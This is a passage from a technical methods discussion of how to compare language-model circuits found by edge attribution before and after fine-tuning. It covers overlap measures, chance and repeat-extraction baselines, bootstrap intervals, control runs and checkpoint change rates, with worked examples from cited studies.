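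Circuits shrink by about this much in practice. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) studied four behaviours in eight models from four families, with three random seeds for each combination. The behaviours were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, repeating a sequence seen earlier in the prompt, and completing the documentation of a Python function. For each model, he selected the smallest circuit whose accuracy was within 0.05 of that model's accuracy with every edge intact.

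Ordinary supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, followed by the same EAP-IG search, gave circuits about half the size of those in the unmodified models. They were smaller in 24 of the 32 combinations of behaviour and model. Fine-tuning also concentrated the attribution on fewer edges, which would explain why fewer were enough to reach the required accuracy. This result concerns only circuit size, whereas the example above also assumes that the smaller circuit lies wholly inside the larger one. If it did not, the Jaccard similarity would be below 0.5.

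The paper's main experiment comes closer to a nested pair. Its method, circuit condensation, trains a model so that a behaviour needs fewer edges. Each round removes the lowest-scoring edges, then trains a LoRA adapter to reproduce the original model's output through the remaining ones. The procedure keeps the cut only if task accuracy and general language performance stay within set limits. The resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than EAP-IG circuits from the unmodified models. In the median case, the unmodified model's circuit contained 100% of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8% of a random set of the same size.

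The Jaccard similarity of two circuits can't exceed the size of the smaller divided by the size of the larger. If a condensed circuit is 8.1 times smaller than the original, the maximum is 0.12, even if all its edges come from the original. In the most extreme run, where the sizes differed 316-fold, the maximum is 0.003. Someone who saw only these values might think training had built an entirely new circuit.

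The overlap coefficient avoids this problem but creates the opposite one. Some condensed circuits had only three edges. If all three were in a base circuit of 1,000 edges, the overlap coefficient would be 1, even though 99.7% of the base circuit's edges were missing. The coefficient also divides by the size of the smaller circuit, so it may measure the fraction of base edges retained for one fine-tuned model and the fraction of fine-tuned edges inherited from the base circuit for another.

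Unequal circuit sizes can also make repeated runs of one procedure look unstable. When Senthil Kumar compared condensed indirect-object circuits across seeds, a median of 93% of the smaller circuit's edges were in the larger, but the median Jaccard similarity was 0.53. With 93% containment, two circuits of equal size would have a Jaccard similarity of 0.87, while a similarity of 0.53 would require one to be about 1.7 times the size of the other. Most of the apparent instability therefore seems to come from differences in when the procedure stopped removing edges.

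The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. Senthil Kumar checked his GPT-2 small circuits against the 26 heads that Wang, Variengien and colleagues identified for the indirect-object task. The unmodified model's circuit had 61 heads, including 25 of the 26, while the condensed circuit had 24, including 17. The unmodified model's circuit is closer to the published circuit by the share of published heads recovered (0.96 against 0.65). The condensed circuit is closer by Jaccard similarity (0.52 against 0.40), because it contains far fewer heads outside the published one.

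Keeping the same number of edges in both models removes the limit on Jaccard similarity, but the fine-tuned circuit must then include edges that the model may not need. In the nested example, the fine-tuned circuit would grow from 500 edges to 1,000. If the graph has 32,491 edges, like that of GPT-2 small, and the order of the remaining edges is essentially noise, the 500 additions will include only about 8 more edges from the base circuit, and the Jaccard similarity will fall from 0.5 to 0.34. If the edges that dropped out are still next in the ranking, as in the 13-edge example, the similarity will rise instead. Computing the overlap with and without matching the circuit sizes therefore helps show whether the lost edges merely weakened or stopped mattering.

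### Counting nodes or counting edges

The two circuits in the 13-edge example have six distinct nodes between them and share four, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.67 for nodes. For edges, it is 0.33. If researchers derive the nodes from the selected edges, node similarity will usually be higher than edge similarity, because a node stays in the circuit as long as any one of its edges does.

Random edges show how large this effect can be. Two sets of 1,000 edges, drawn at random from the 32,491 in GPT-2 small, share about 31 edges on average, a Jaccard similarity of about 0.016. But each node in that graph has at least 157 edges, so a random 3% of all edges will almost certainly include at least one of them. Both sets will therefore nearly always contain all 158 nodes, and their node similarity will be very close to 1. Such a result is not evidence that the components stayed the same while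 the connections changed, because the two sets are unrelated.

Real circuits concentrate on fewer nodes, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose a head has 20 edges in the base circuit and fine-tuning replaces 80% of the circuit's edges at random. The head leaves the circuit only if it loses all 20 edges and gains none. The chance of losing all 20 is 0.8²⁰, about 1%. So at least about 99% of such heads stay, while the Jaccard similarity of the edges is only 0.11.

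We would therefore expect a study to find more change in edges than in nodes, even if edges had no special role. This is relevant to the early dispute over fine-tuning, in which Wang, Hu and colleagues reported that edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes during training. It may also partly explain why Pandere and colleagues found lower edge overlap in every model family. To show that fine-tuning changes connections in particular, a study would need to find a larger gap between nodes and edges than random replacement would produce.

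Still, comparing edges can reveal a change that comparing nodes misses. Suppose the base circuit has two paths from input to output, one through head A and then C, and the other through head B and then D. After fine-tuning, A feeds D and B feeds C. Both circuits contain the same six nodes (the four heads, the input and the output), so their node similarity is 1. They share four of their six edges, a Jaccard similarity of 0.5. The two edges that changed determine which information reaches C and D.

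The overlap also depends on how edges are defined. Senthil Kumar's graph of GPT-2 small has only 2,041 edges, because all the heads in a layer share one input. Each of his edges into an attention layer covers 36 of the edges that Hanna and colleagues count. Such an edge can remain in the circuit even if fine-tuning changes which head uses its signal, so the coarser graph will tend to give higher overlap. For one check, he used an even coarser graph with 325 edges, in which each attention layer is a single component.

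A study can also select circuits by their edges but compare them by their components. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for 200 factual questions from GPT-2 Large, keeping the top 3,000 edges for each. They calculated Jaccard similarity between the circuits' sets of components and found more overlap than between random component sets of the same sizes. This is a reasonable way to test whether the model uses the same parts for different facts, but the results aren't comparable with Jaccard similarities between the edge sets of circuits of the same size.

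### Using the scores

Set measures count the strongest and weakest edges in a circuit equally. Weighted Jaccard accounts for edge strength, and there is some evidence that the resulting similarity score relates to how training affects a model. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reforming the Mechanism*, extracted circuits for different patterns of logical reasoning from Qwen-2.5-3B, keeping the top 5% of edges. They then fine-tuned the model on one pattern and measured how much its accuracy on the others changed. Accuracy changed more on patterns whose circuits were more similar to that of the trained pattern.

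They report this for three measures of distance, but two of them are effectively the same, so a result that holds for both counts as only one confirmation. One is 1 minus the weighted Jaccard. The other, which they call edit distance, divides Σ|x − y| by Σ max(x, y). The difference between two numbers is the larger minus the smaller, so Σ|x − y| equals Σ max(x, y) − Σ min(x, y), and the edit distance is also 1 minus the weighted Jaccard. As printed, the two formulas differ only by a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

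The third measure, optimal transport distance, adds information about how far importance has moved. It treats each circuit's scores as piles of sand on its edges and finds the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other. Moving importance to a nearby edge takes less work than moving it to a distant one, so a circuit that shifted by one layer counts as closer to the original than one that moved across the network. The researcher has to decide what "nearby" means, and Lei and colleagues suggest using properties such as the layer, the head and the type of component.

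Two heads in the same layer may be close together in the diagram but have unrelated functions. In one control, Senthil Kumar replaced each head that fed the output of a condensed circuit with another head from the same layer. Median accuracy fell by 0.62, and 30 of the 32 circuits did no better than chance. A transport distance that assigned little distance to such swaps would rate those damaged circuits as nearly unchanged. If the question is only whether processing moved earlier or later in the network, the depth centre of gravity, which is the average layer of the circuit weighted by importance, is easier to interpret.

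Weighted measures also depend on the scale of the scores. If fine-tuning doubled the effect of every edge, the circuit would differ only in strength, but the weighted Jaccard would be 0.5. Dividing each model's scores by their total before comparing them removes this dependence. It also removes any evidence that the whole circuit became stronger, so a study should report the two totals separately.

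If the scores are absolute values, weighted Jaccard also misses a reversed signal, as in the earlier example of the S-inhibition heads. One solution is to give each edge two entries, one for a positive score and one for a negative score, and set the unused entry to zero. An edge that changed sign then contributes nothing to the overlap. A simpler option is to report how many of the shared edges kept their sign.

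Rank correlation includes every edge in the graph, which is usually a weakness when comparing circuits. If two versions of GPT-2 small had the same top 1,000 edges in the same order, but the other 31,491 edges, whose effects are close to zero, were in random order, the rank correlation would be only about 0.09. If instead the top 1,000 edges swapped places with the next 1,000 and all the others stayed where they were, the correlation would be 0.9997, even though the two circuits, taken as the top 1,000 edges, would have no edge in common.

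The correlation therefore mostly describes edges that nobody would include in a circuit. Calculating it only over edges in at least one model's circuit removes most of these, but biases the correlation downward, because an edge in only one circuit necessarily ranks high in one model and low in the other. It is safer to fix the set in advance, for example as the base model's top 1,000 edges, and check whether those edges rank in a similar order in the fine-tuned model.

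Rank correlation works better when every edge in the graph is of interest. Senthil Kumar used it to check whether EAP-IG scores matched the effects of patching each edge individually in his 325-edge graph of GPT-2 small. The correlation was 0.545, compared with −0.055 for a random ranking.

### Which measures to report together

The most useful counts a study can publish are the number of edges in each of the two circuits and the number they share. Readers can use these three counts to calculate Jaccard, Dice, the overlap coefficient, retention and the new share. The study should also report the total number of edges in the graph, because random circuits overlap too, by an amount that depends on that total.

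Retention and the new share are the best main measures because together they distinguish a circuit that shrank from one that grew or exchanged edges. Jaccard similarity is worth adding because many papers use it. Comparing the shared fraction at several values of k, such as 100, 500 and 1,000, shows whether the result depends on the cut-off.

A weighted Jaccard on rescaled scores then shows whether the edges that changed were important, if the study also reports sign changes. Node overlap can accompany the edge figures if the study explains how it chose the nodes, but it is a poor substitute for them. Rank correlation over the whole graph is best left out.

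A full report for the 13-edge example would take only a few lines: "The base circuit has 8 of the 13 possible edges and the fine-tuned circuit has 4. They share 3 edges. Retention is 0.38, the new share is 0.25 and Jaccard similarity is 0.33. At equal size, the models share 3 of their top 4 edges and 7 of their top 8. The three strongest edges are the same in both models, and most of the edges that left the circuit are just below the cut-off."

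## Finding the level that chance and noise would give

A Jaccard similarity of 0.45 between a base circuit and a fine-tuned circuit could mean that training changed the circuit considerably or hardly at all, depending on the scores that chance and noise would give. Random sets of edges overlap, so unrelated circuits score above 0. Extractions from one unchanged model differ when the prompts differ, so an unchanged circuit may score below 1. If random sets would score 0.33 and repeated extractions 0.48, then 0.45 is almost as high as an unchanged circuit would score. If those scores would be 0.02 and 0.95, then 0.45 is far lower than noise would explain, and training changed the circuit considerably.

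### What random sets share

Suppose a graph has N edges, and two circuits contain a and b of them. If the circuits were random, each of the a edges would have a b/N chance of also being in the other circuit. Adding up these chances gives:

expected number of shared edges = ab / N

For two sets of 1,000 edges from GPT-2 small's 32,491, this gives the 31 shared edges mentioned earlier, a chance Jaccard similarity of 0.016.

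Suppose a researcher keeps 288 of a model's 576 attention heads. Two random selections of this size share 288 × 288 / 576 = 144 heads on average and together contain 432, a Jaccard similarity of 0.33. Retention would be 50% by chance, so a study of supervised or reinforcement training that reports 60% of heads retained has found only slightly more overlap than chance.

If both circuits contain the same fraction p of the graph, chance retention is p and the chance Jaccard similarity is p / (2 − p).

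| Share of the graph kept | Chance Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.026 |
| 10% | 0.053 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.60 |

The chance level therefore depends on how the researcher draws the graph. Senthil Kumar used a coarser graph of GPT-2 small with 2,041 edges, so a 1,000-edge circuit contains almost half of them. The chance Jaccard similarity between two circuits of that size is 0.32, about 20 times the figure for the same number of edges in the finer graph.

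Individual random pairs vary around the average. The number of shared edges X follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(X = x) = C(a, x) · C(N − a, b − x) / C(N, b)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the 1,000-edge circuits, about 95% of random pairs share between 20 and 41 edges, which gives similarities of 0.010 to 0.021. For the 288-head selections, about 95% share between 132 and 156 heads, which gives similarities of 0.30 to 0.37, so an observed head similarity of 0.36 would be consistent with chance.

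### Stricter random comparisons

The overlap between almost any two real circuits will exceed this baseline, because circuits tend to concentrate in certain parts of the network. If two circuits mostly use the middle layers, they will share more edges than sets drawn at random from the whole graph, even if their choices of edges within those layers are unrelated.

A layer-matched baseline accounts for this by comparing each circuit with random edges from the same layers:

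1. Group the graph's edges by the layer they leave, the layer they enter and the types of component they connect.
2. Count how many edges each circuit has in every group.
3. For each circuit, draw the same number of random edges from every group.
4. Calculate the Jaccard similarity of the two random circuits.
5. Repeat the draw several thousand times to get an average and a range.

The expected number of shared edges is now the sum of ab / N over the groups, with a, b and N counted within each group. Suppose that two 1,000-edge circuits each take 800 edges from the same group of 4,000 and 200 from the remaining 28,491. By chance, they would share 800² / 4,000 = 160 edges in the first group and about 1 elsewhere. The Jaccard similarity expected by chance is then 0.088, more than five times the unmatched figure.

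Both the unmatched and the layer-matched baselines are worth reporting. The unmatched baseline tests for any agreement between the circuits, including agreement that arises because fine-tuning left the circuit in the same layers. The layer-matched baseline removes that form of preservation from the result, so it tests for agreement on particular connections.

The choice of baseline can change a conclusion. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small transformers to predict the next step of logic proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero, so this was not a comparison before and after fine-tuning. They grouped connections by layer and type and took the ten highest-scoring groups in each model. The average Jaccard similarity between the two models' sets was 0.163. Uniform random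 draws averaged 0.126 and matched or exceeded the observed value 4% of the time. Draws that favoured high-scoring groups averaged 0.155 and matched or exceeded it 32% of the time. Most of the apparent agreement could therefore come from a general tendency for the same groups to score highly.

The chance level can also explain a difference between two models. When Sheng and Fu compared ordinary and sparse models after supervised training, the similarity was 0.14 with eight layers and 0.41 with four. The chance levels were 0.14 and 0.39, so chance accounts for nearly all of the difference.

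Their comparison of attention heads has a different problem. They ranked heads by the number of selected connections, and many heads tied. The code broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, so it tended to choose the same heads in both models. The similarity was 0.67 with this rule and 0.028 when they broke ties at random. A random baseline won't reveal this effect unless it uses the same tie-breaking rule as the study.

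Researchers sometimes draw the random sets only from elements that appeared in at least one result. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), a study of search engines, does this with the web pages that any of four engines returned. For circuits, this would exclude the many edges that no extraction selects. But the pool of edges must come from more than the two circuits being compared. If it contains only their own edges, random sets of the same sizes can never overlap less than the real circuits do, so even a well-preserved circuit would seem to overlap no more than expected by chance.

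It also helps to compare the fine-tuned circuit with the base model's circuit for an unrelated task, since the two may share parts that the model uses for everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that, in Gemma-2 models, EAP-IG circuits for any two of the tasks it studied had Jaccard similarities of 0.62 to 1.00 at the component level. The circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification were identical. A component similarity of 0.7 before and after fine-tuning might therefore reflect only these shared parts. Circuits made of individual neurons mostly had similarities of at most 0.19, so the problem is smaller at that level.

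### Repeating the extraction

The repeat-extraction level is the overlap between circuits that the same method finds in the same unchanged model using different prompts. EAP-IG would normally return the same circuit for the same prompts, so rerunning it on them is not very informative.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of the Llama model. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement and "greater-than", in which the model predicts a year later than the one in the prompt. They made three kinds of change:

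- **Data.** They used bootstrap samples, new datasets of the same kind, and paraphrases. A bootstrap sample has as many prompts as the original dataset, drawn at random with replacement, so some prompts appear twice and about 37% don't appear. They drew 100 samples for each combination.
- **Extraction settings.** They changed the attribution method, how it combined scores across prompts, and what replaced the activations of removed edges: values from the corrupted prompt or averages.
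- **Corruption.** They added random noise of nine different strengths to the token embeddings instead of using one corrupted prompt.

The table gives the average Jaccard similarity between pairs of EAP-IG circuits when only the data changed. They did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New data | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
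| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Subject-verb, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | |
| Subject-verb, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | |
| Subject-verb, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

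If these figures applied to a fine-tuning study, a similarity of 0.56 could be entirely due to the sample of prompts. But the circuits in this experiment were unusually small. The perfect score for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement comes from a circuit with only one edge, and the bootstrap average without that score is 0.50. With the default settings, the other circuits had between 7 and 26 edges. Replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers the similarity to 0.75.

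Many of the circuits also failed to reproduce the model's behaviour. On the indirect-object task, the bootstrap circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of prompts. Larger, more faithful circuits might not vary as much.

A bootstrap should roughly imitate the variation between new samples of the same size, so the bootstrap and new-data columns should be similar, but they aren't. The share of wrong answers also differed, at 69% for the bootstrap circuits in the example above and 22% for those from new data. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than individual edges are to sampling noise, but the two conditions may have differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts.

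Changing the extraction settings could lower the overlap much further. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, two versions of EAP-IG gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared three edges, a similarity of 0.086. Because the circuits differed in size, their similarity couldn't have exceeded 0.36.

Méloux and colleagues also varied several settings at once and collected 330 greater-than circuits from GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges (about 1.4%) appeared in any of them. The circuits still differed a lot, since only seven edges appeared in more than 80% of them and about half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10%. Uniform chance is an easy baseline to beat because the circuits all draw on this small set of edges. Two circuits of 50 edges picked at random from the whole graph would share 0.08 edges on average, but they would share about 5 if picked at random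 from the 464.

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average similarity is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only the one-edge circuit in the table would qualify. A single cut-off ignores circuit size and the chance level, so reporting the repeat-extraction level itself is more useful.

That level also depends on the number of prompts. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, extracted 20 circuits per image class at each of five sample sizes, from 8 to 128 inputs. Average similarity rose with each increase in sample size. A fine-tuning study that extracts its circuits from 500 prompts should therefore use 500 for the repeat extraction too. Splitting the original 500 into halves needs no extra prompts, and *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used this kind of split to check its comparisons between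 tasks. But each half has only 250 prompts, so the two halves' circuits will probably be less similar than circuits from two sets of 500.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, used a design that is better when prompts are plentiful. They drew four separate sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, extracted a circuit from each set and compared all six pairs at a range of circuit sizes. They also tested CEAP, a version of EAP-IG that gives more weight to the slope at steps where the edge's activation changes more. CEAP's circuits were at least as similar across samples as EAP-IG's, so some of the variation comes from the scoring method rather than the model.

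The wording of the prompts also affects which circuit is extracted. When Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb sentences in GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups by template, with almost no overlap between the groups. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found average similarities of 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of the same task when each circuit contained the top 5% of edges. Every sample should therefore contain the same mix of templates, or the repeat-extraction level will include differences between templates.

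Using more prompts may not remove all the variation, because several circuits can sometimes reproduce the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found similarities of 0.37 to 0.79 between pairs of circuits, including some pairs that came from repeated draws of similarly common words.

### Edges near the cut-off

Much of this instability probably comes from edges with similar scores. In the invented example below, each circuit contains the six highest-scoring edges.

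| Edge | First score | Second score | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | both |
| B | 80 | 80 | both |
| C | 60 | 60 | both |
| D | 10.3 | 10.0 | first only |
| E | 10.2 | 9.9 | first only |
| F | 10.1 | 9.8 | first only |
| G | 10.0 | 10.3 | second only |
| H | 9.9 | 10.2 | second only |
| I | 9.8 | 10.1 | second only |
| J | 9.7 | 9.7 | neither |

No score changed by more than 0.3, and the changes add up to 0.6% of the total attribution, so the weighted Jaccard similarity is 0.99. Yet half of the edges in the circuit changed, which gives an unweighted Jaccard similarity of 0.33. Either a new sample of prompts or a slight effect of training could cause such small changes in the scores.

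Real scores are noisy enough for this to matter. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that the exact effect of patching an edge often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. For the faster EAP estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts still leaves a standard error of 10% of the score. If scores are also inversely proportional to rank, about 200 edges would score within 10% of the cut-off for a 1,000-edge circuit, on either side, and could easily cross it.

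*CIRCUS* (2026) supports this explanation. It extracted a circuit under each of 25 settings and counted how often each edge appeared. Only 2.5% of the edges appeared in all 25 circuits, and 73% appeared in fewer than half. Edges that appeared in all 25 had, on average, about 70 times the influence of edges that appeared in just one. However, the correlation between an edge's stability and the effect of removing it was only 0.29, so unstable edges can still be important.

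A fine-tuning study could allow for this by using the categories in *Seeing Through Circuits*, which calls an edge stable if it appears in more than 90% of repeated extractions and unstable if it appears in fewer than 50%. The study could then count an edge as lost only if it was stable in the base model and unstable in the fine-tuned model. In the example above, edges D to I would probably fall in neither category, so they wouldn't count as lost or gained.

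Fine-tuning can also move edges across the cut-off by changing the scores in general. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, studied four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters on mathematical problems. In each pair, one model had already received supervised training, and the other came from it through either reinforcement learning or DPO. They estimated every edge's score with a version of EAP and calculated three statistics:

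- **Activation intensity**, the average absolute score.
- **Information complexity**, the entropy of a histogram of the absolute scores, which is higher when the scores are spread across more of its bins.
- **Kurtosis**, which is high when a few edges have scores far from the rest.

In the three pairs with reinforcement learning, intensity and entropy generally rose while kurtosis fell. For example, intensity in the Mistral pair rose by 13% on the MATH benchmark when the analysis covered the longest sections of the answers, and kurtosis fell from 285 to 220. Most exceptions occurred when the analysis covered only the start of each answer. In the pair with DPO, kurtosis also fell, but intensity and entropy showed no consistent trend.

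Zhang and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that reinforcement learning engages more of the model's pathways. But they calculated each model's scores on its own generated answer, so some of the difference between models could come from the answers themselves. They also didn't measure how many edges two circuits shared, so the reader has to work out the consequences for overlap separately.

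If every score rose by 13%, the top 1,000 edges would stay the same, but more edges would pass a fixed threshold. In the example with scores inversely proportional to rank, the number would rise from 1,000 to about 1,130, so about 130 edges would look new and the Jaccard similarity would be about 0.88.

A flatter distribution of scores can affect the top 1,000 as well, because more edges are near the cut-off. If scores were inversely proportional to the square root of rank, about 400 edges would be within 10% of the cut-off instead of 200. The fine-tuned model's circuit would then vary more between samples, so researchers should measure the repeat-extraction level in both models.

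To see how much a result depends on the cut-off, the researcher runs an edge-budget sweep, comparing the models at many circuit sizes and plotting the observed overlap alongside the chance and repeat-extraction levels. In the ten-edge example, the Jaccard similarity is 1 with three edges, 0.33 with six and 1 again with nine. A brief dip like this suggests that edges with similar scores have changed places in the ranking, while a low value across the whole range suggests a broader change.

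The chance curve is necessary because random overlap increases with circuit size. For GPT-2 small, the chance Jaccard similarity is 0.0015 with 100 edges, 0.016 with 1,000 and 0.18 with 10,000. A sweep over circuit sizes also needs an upper limit. When Zhao and colleagues edited facts in GPT-2 Large by retraining only the modules in a circuit, accuracy stopped improving much beyond 2,000 edges. Their experiment didn't measure overlap, but a similar test could show where additional edges stop contributing to a task.

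### Placing a result between the two levels

A simple rescaling puts the observed overlap on a scale from the chance level to the repeat-extraction level:

rescaled overlap = (observed − chance) / (repeat extraction − chance)

This score is an illustration, not an established statistic. A score of 0 means the circuits are no more similar than random ones, and 1 means they are as similar as two extractions from an unchanged model. The same observed similarity can give quite different scores, as in these invented cases.

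| Circuit | Chance | Repeat extraction | Observed | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of 32,491 edges | 0.016 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 288 of 576 heads | 0.333 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

A rescaled overlap of 0.63 means that the observed similarity is 63% of the way from the random level to the level for an unchanged model, not that 63% of the mechanism survived.

All the comparisons in the formula must treat the prompts the same way. Using identical prompts for the base and fine-tuned models gives both circuits some of the same sampling noise, which can raise their overlap above the repeat-extraction level. To avoid this, researchers can draw two separate sets of prompts and extract a circuit from each model with each set. Comparing the two circuits from the same model gives the repeat-extraction level. Researchers can then measure the observed overlap by comparing the base circuit from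 one set with the fine-tuned circuit from the other, and averaging the two pairings.

The formula becomes unreliable when the chance level is close to the similarity between repeat extractions. When Sheng and Fu repeated the extraction in their sparse model, the similarity was about 0.79, but the chance level was about 0.76. With those values, increasing the observed similarity from 0.77 to 0.78 would double the rescaled result from 0.33 to 0.67. A different measure may leave a wider gap. Sheng and Fu also compared the full rankings using a measure that gives more weight to the highest positions. The rankings scored 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.4 for random orders.

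### Bootstrap intervals, training seeds and control runs

A bootstrap interval over prompts estimates how much the overlap between two circuits might vary with another sample of similar prompts. To calculate one, researchers would draw a bootstrap sample of the prompts, use it to extract both models' circuits, record their overlap and repeat many times. Resampling adds noise to the noise already in the original dataset, so the bootstrap overlaps may be lower on average than the original overlap.

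Intervals for individual edges can help with selection, but they are easy to miscalculate. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) keeps edges whose scores have a consistent sign, using this interval:

μ ± z · σ / √τ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of an edge's score across τ bootstrap samples, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. σ already estimates the standard error of the score, so dividing it by √τ makes the interval shrink with more bootstrap samples, even when the number of prompts stays the same. With 100 bootstrap samples, the interval is ten times too narrow. The filter may still remove some noisy edges, but its confidence level is not 95%.

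Even a correct interval covers only variation between prompts like those in the dataset. It doesn't cover new templates, a different corruption, another extraction method, or another training run, which could have produced a different fine-tuned model.

Researchers need to fine-tune the model several times with different random seeds, which change the order of the examples and, with LoRA, the starting values of the new matrices. They also need a control run that trains the same base model on unrelated data, with the same number of steps, learning rate and other settings. Training on almost anything may move some edges across the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit, so low overlap with the base model's circuit doesn't show that the task data caused the change.

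Suppose a study with separate prompt sets found these average similarities:

| Circuits compared | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| Base model, extracted twice | 0.70 |
| Two target runs with different seeds | 0.60 |
| Base model and control run | 0.55 |
| Base model and target run | 0.45 |

The target run lowers the similarity by 0.25 from the repeat-extraction level, but training on unrelated data lowers it by 0.15. Only the remaining 0.10 is evidence of an effect specific to the task data, and only if it is larger than the differences between seeds. The target runs resemble one another more than they resemble the base model, which suggests that training changed the circuit in a partly consistent way. If they were only as similar to one another as they are to the base model (0.45), much of the change could depend on the seed.

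Several seeds on one model and dataset still don't show what fine-tuning does in general. Senthil Kumar counted the three seeds for each task and model as one observation in his statistical tests, because they used the same model and data.

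## Overlap measured while a model is being fine-tuned

Some researchers extract circuits from checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals during training, to see when edges change and whether any disappear and later return. Comparing circuits only before and after fine-tuning can't show this. In their survey of related work, Gupta and colleagues list only two papers that track circuits across fine-tuning checkpoints. One is the arithmetic study in which Wang, Hu and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly changes edges.

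### Arithmetic and the change rate

Wang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. They trained on 80% of each dataset and used the rest to extract circuits and measure accuracy. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 18.3% to 79.2%.

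Their main checkpoint runs used LoRA. They extracted a circuit with EAP-IG from the starting model and from each of ten checkpoints, keeping 5% of the edges so that the circuits would be at least 70% faithful. Counted in the same way as for GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B has about 231,000 edges, so each circuit would contain about 11,600. To summarise a run, they defined a change rate:

change rate = (1/n) Σ Δs(t → t+1) / S₀ × 100%, summed over t = 0, …, n − 1

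Here Δs is the number of edges that change between one checkpoint and the next, S₀ is the number of edges in the initial circuit, and n is the number of steps between checkpoints. The same formula works for nodes. Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes in the three tasks they highlight, although random replacement would also change more edges than nodes. The number of changes per step fell during training, which they describe as the circuit converging.

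Edges also changed faster than nodes with full fine-tuning, with two other methods that train few parameters (AdaLoRA and IA3), and in two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. The change rate was lowest with IA3, which the study attributes to IA3 having fewer trainable parameters. This suggests the rate partly reflects how far training can move the weights.

The formula doesn't measure how different the final circuit is from the initial one. Suppose that a circuit has 1,000 edges and that 100 leave and 100 enter at each of ten steps. If Δs counts both, the change rate is 20% regardless of which edges they are. If the same 100 edges leave at one step and return at the next, the final circuit is identical to the initial one, and their Jaccard similarity is 1. If each step instead replaces a different 100 of the original edges, the final circuit has none of them left, and the similarity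 is 0. Real runs are probably somewhere in between, since edges near the cut-off can easily leave and return.

The rate also depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. Judging by the dataset and batch sizes, the multiplication and division run had about 100 weight updates, while the run on addition and subtraction up to 300 had about 500. With ten evenly spaced checkpoints, consecutive checkpoints would be about 10 updates apart in the first run and 50 in the second. A difference between their change rates could therefore come from the length of training rather than the task.

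### How much change would noise give?

The change rate also has no noise level subtracted from it. If consecutive circuits have the same size, the rate r for one step follows directly from their Jaccard similarity J:

r = 2(1 − J) / (1 + J)

For circuits of equal size, the similarities of 0.37 to 0.79 in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* would correspond to change rates from 92% down to 23%, even without any training.

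Those circuits came from different prompts, but Wang, Hu and colleagues seem to have used the same held-out problems throughout. If so, an unchanged model would give a rate of 0, and the more useful baseline would be a control run on unrelated data, which the study doesn't report.

The paper does report a perturbation test that could be used to estimate how much circuits overlap when they are extracted repeatedly from the same model. The researchers altered between 10% and 90% of the problems, for example changing 7 + 12 to 7 + 15 or 12 + 7 to 12 − 7. They then extracted the circuit again and calculated its Jaccard similarity to the original for the base model, the fine-tuned model and a randomly initialised one. The circuits of both trained models were more stable than those of the random one.

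Extracting the circuit after altering 90% of the problems is close to extracting it again from new prompts. If the similarity were 0.8, for example, changing the prompts would produce a change rate of 22% even if the model stayed the same. The 10% condition is less useful because most of the prompts stay the same. The study plots these similarities but doesn't use them to adjust the change rate.

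The paper uses circuit stability to argue that the base model's circuits are valid despite the model's low accuracy. Stability is weak evidence for this, because a model that makes the same mistake on every problem could also have a stable circuit.

Another training run might change different edges. Between seeds, Senthil Kumar's condensed circuits had median Jaccard similarities from 0.53 for indirect objects to 0.83 for repeated sequences, all at least 45 times chance. Differences in circuit size probably caused much of the remaining disagreement.

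### Choosing layers by their changed edges

Wang, Hu and colleagues also used their circuits to improve training. Their method, CircuitLoRA, works as follows.

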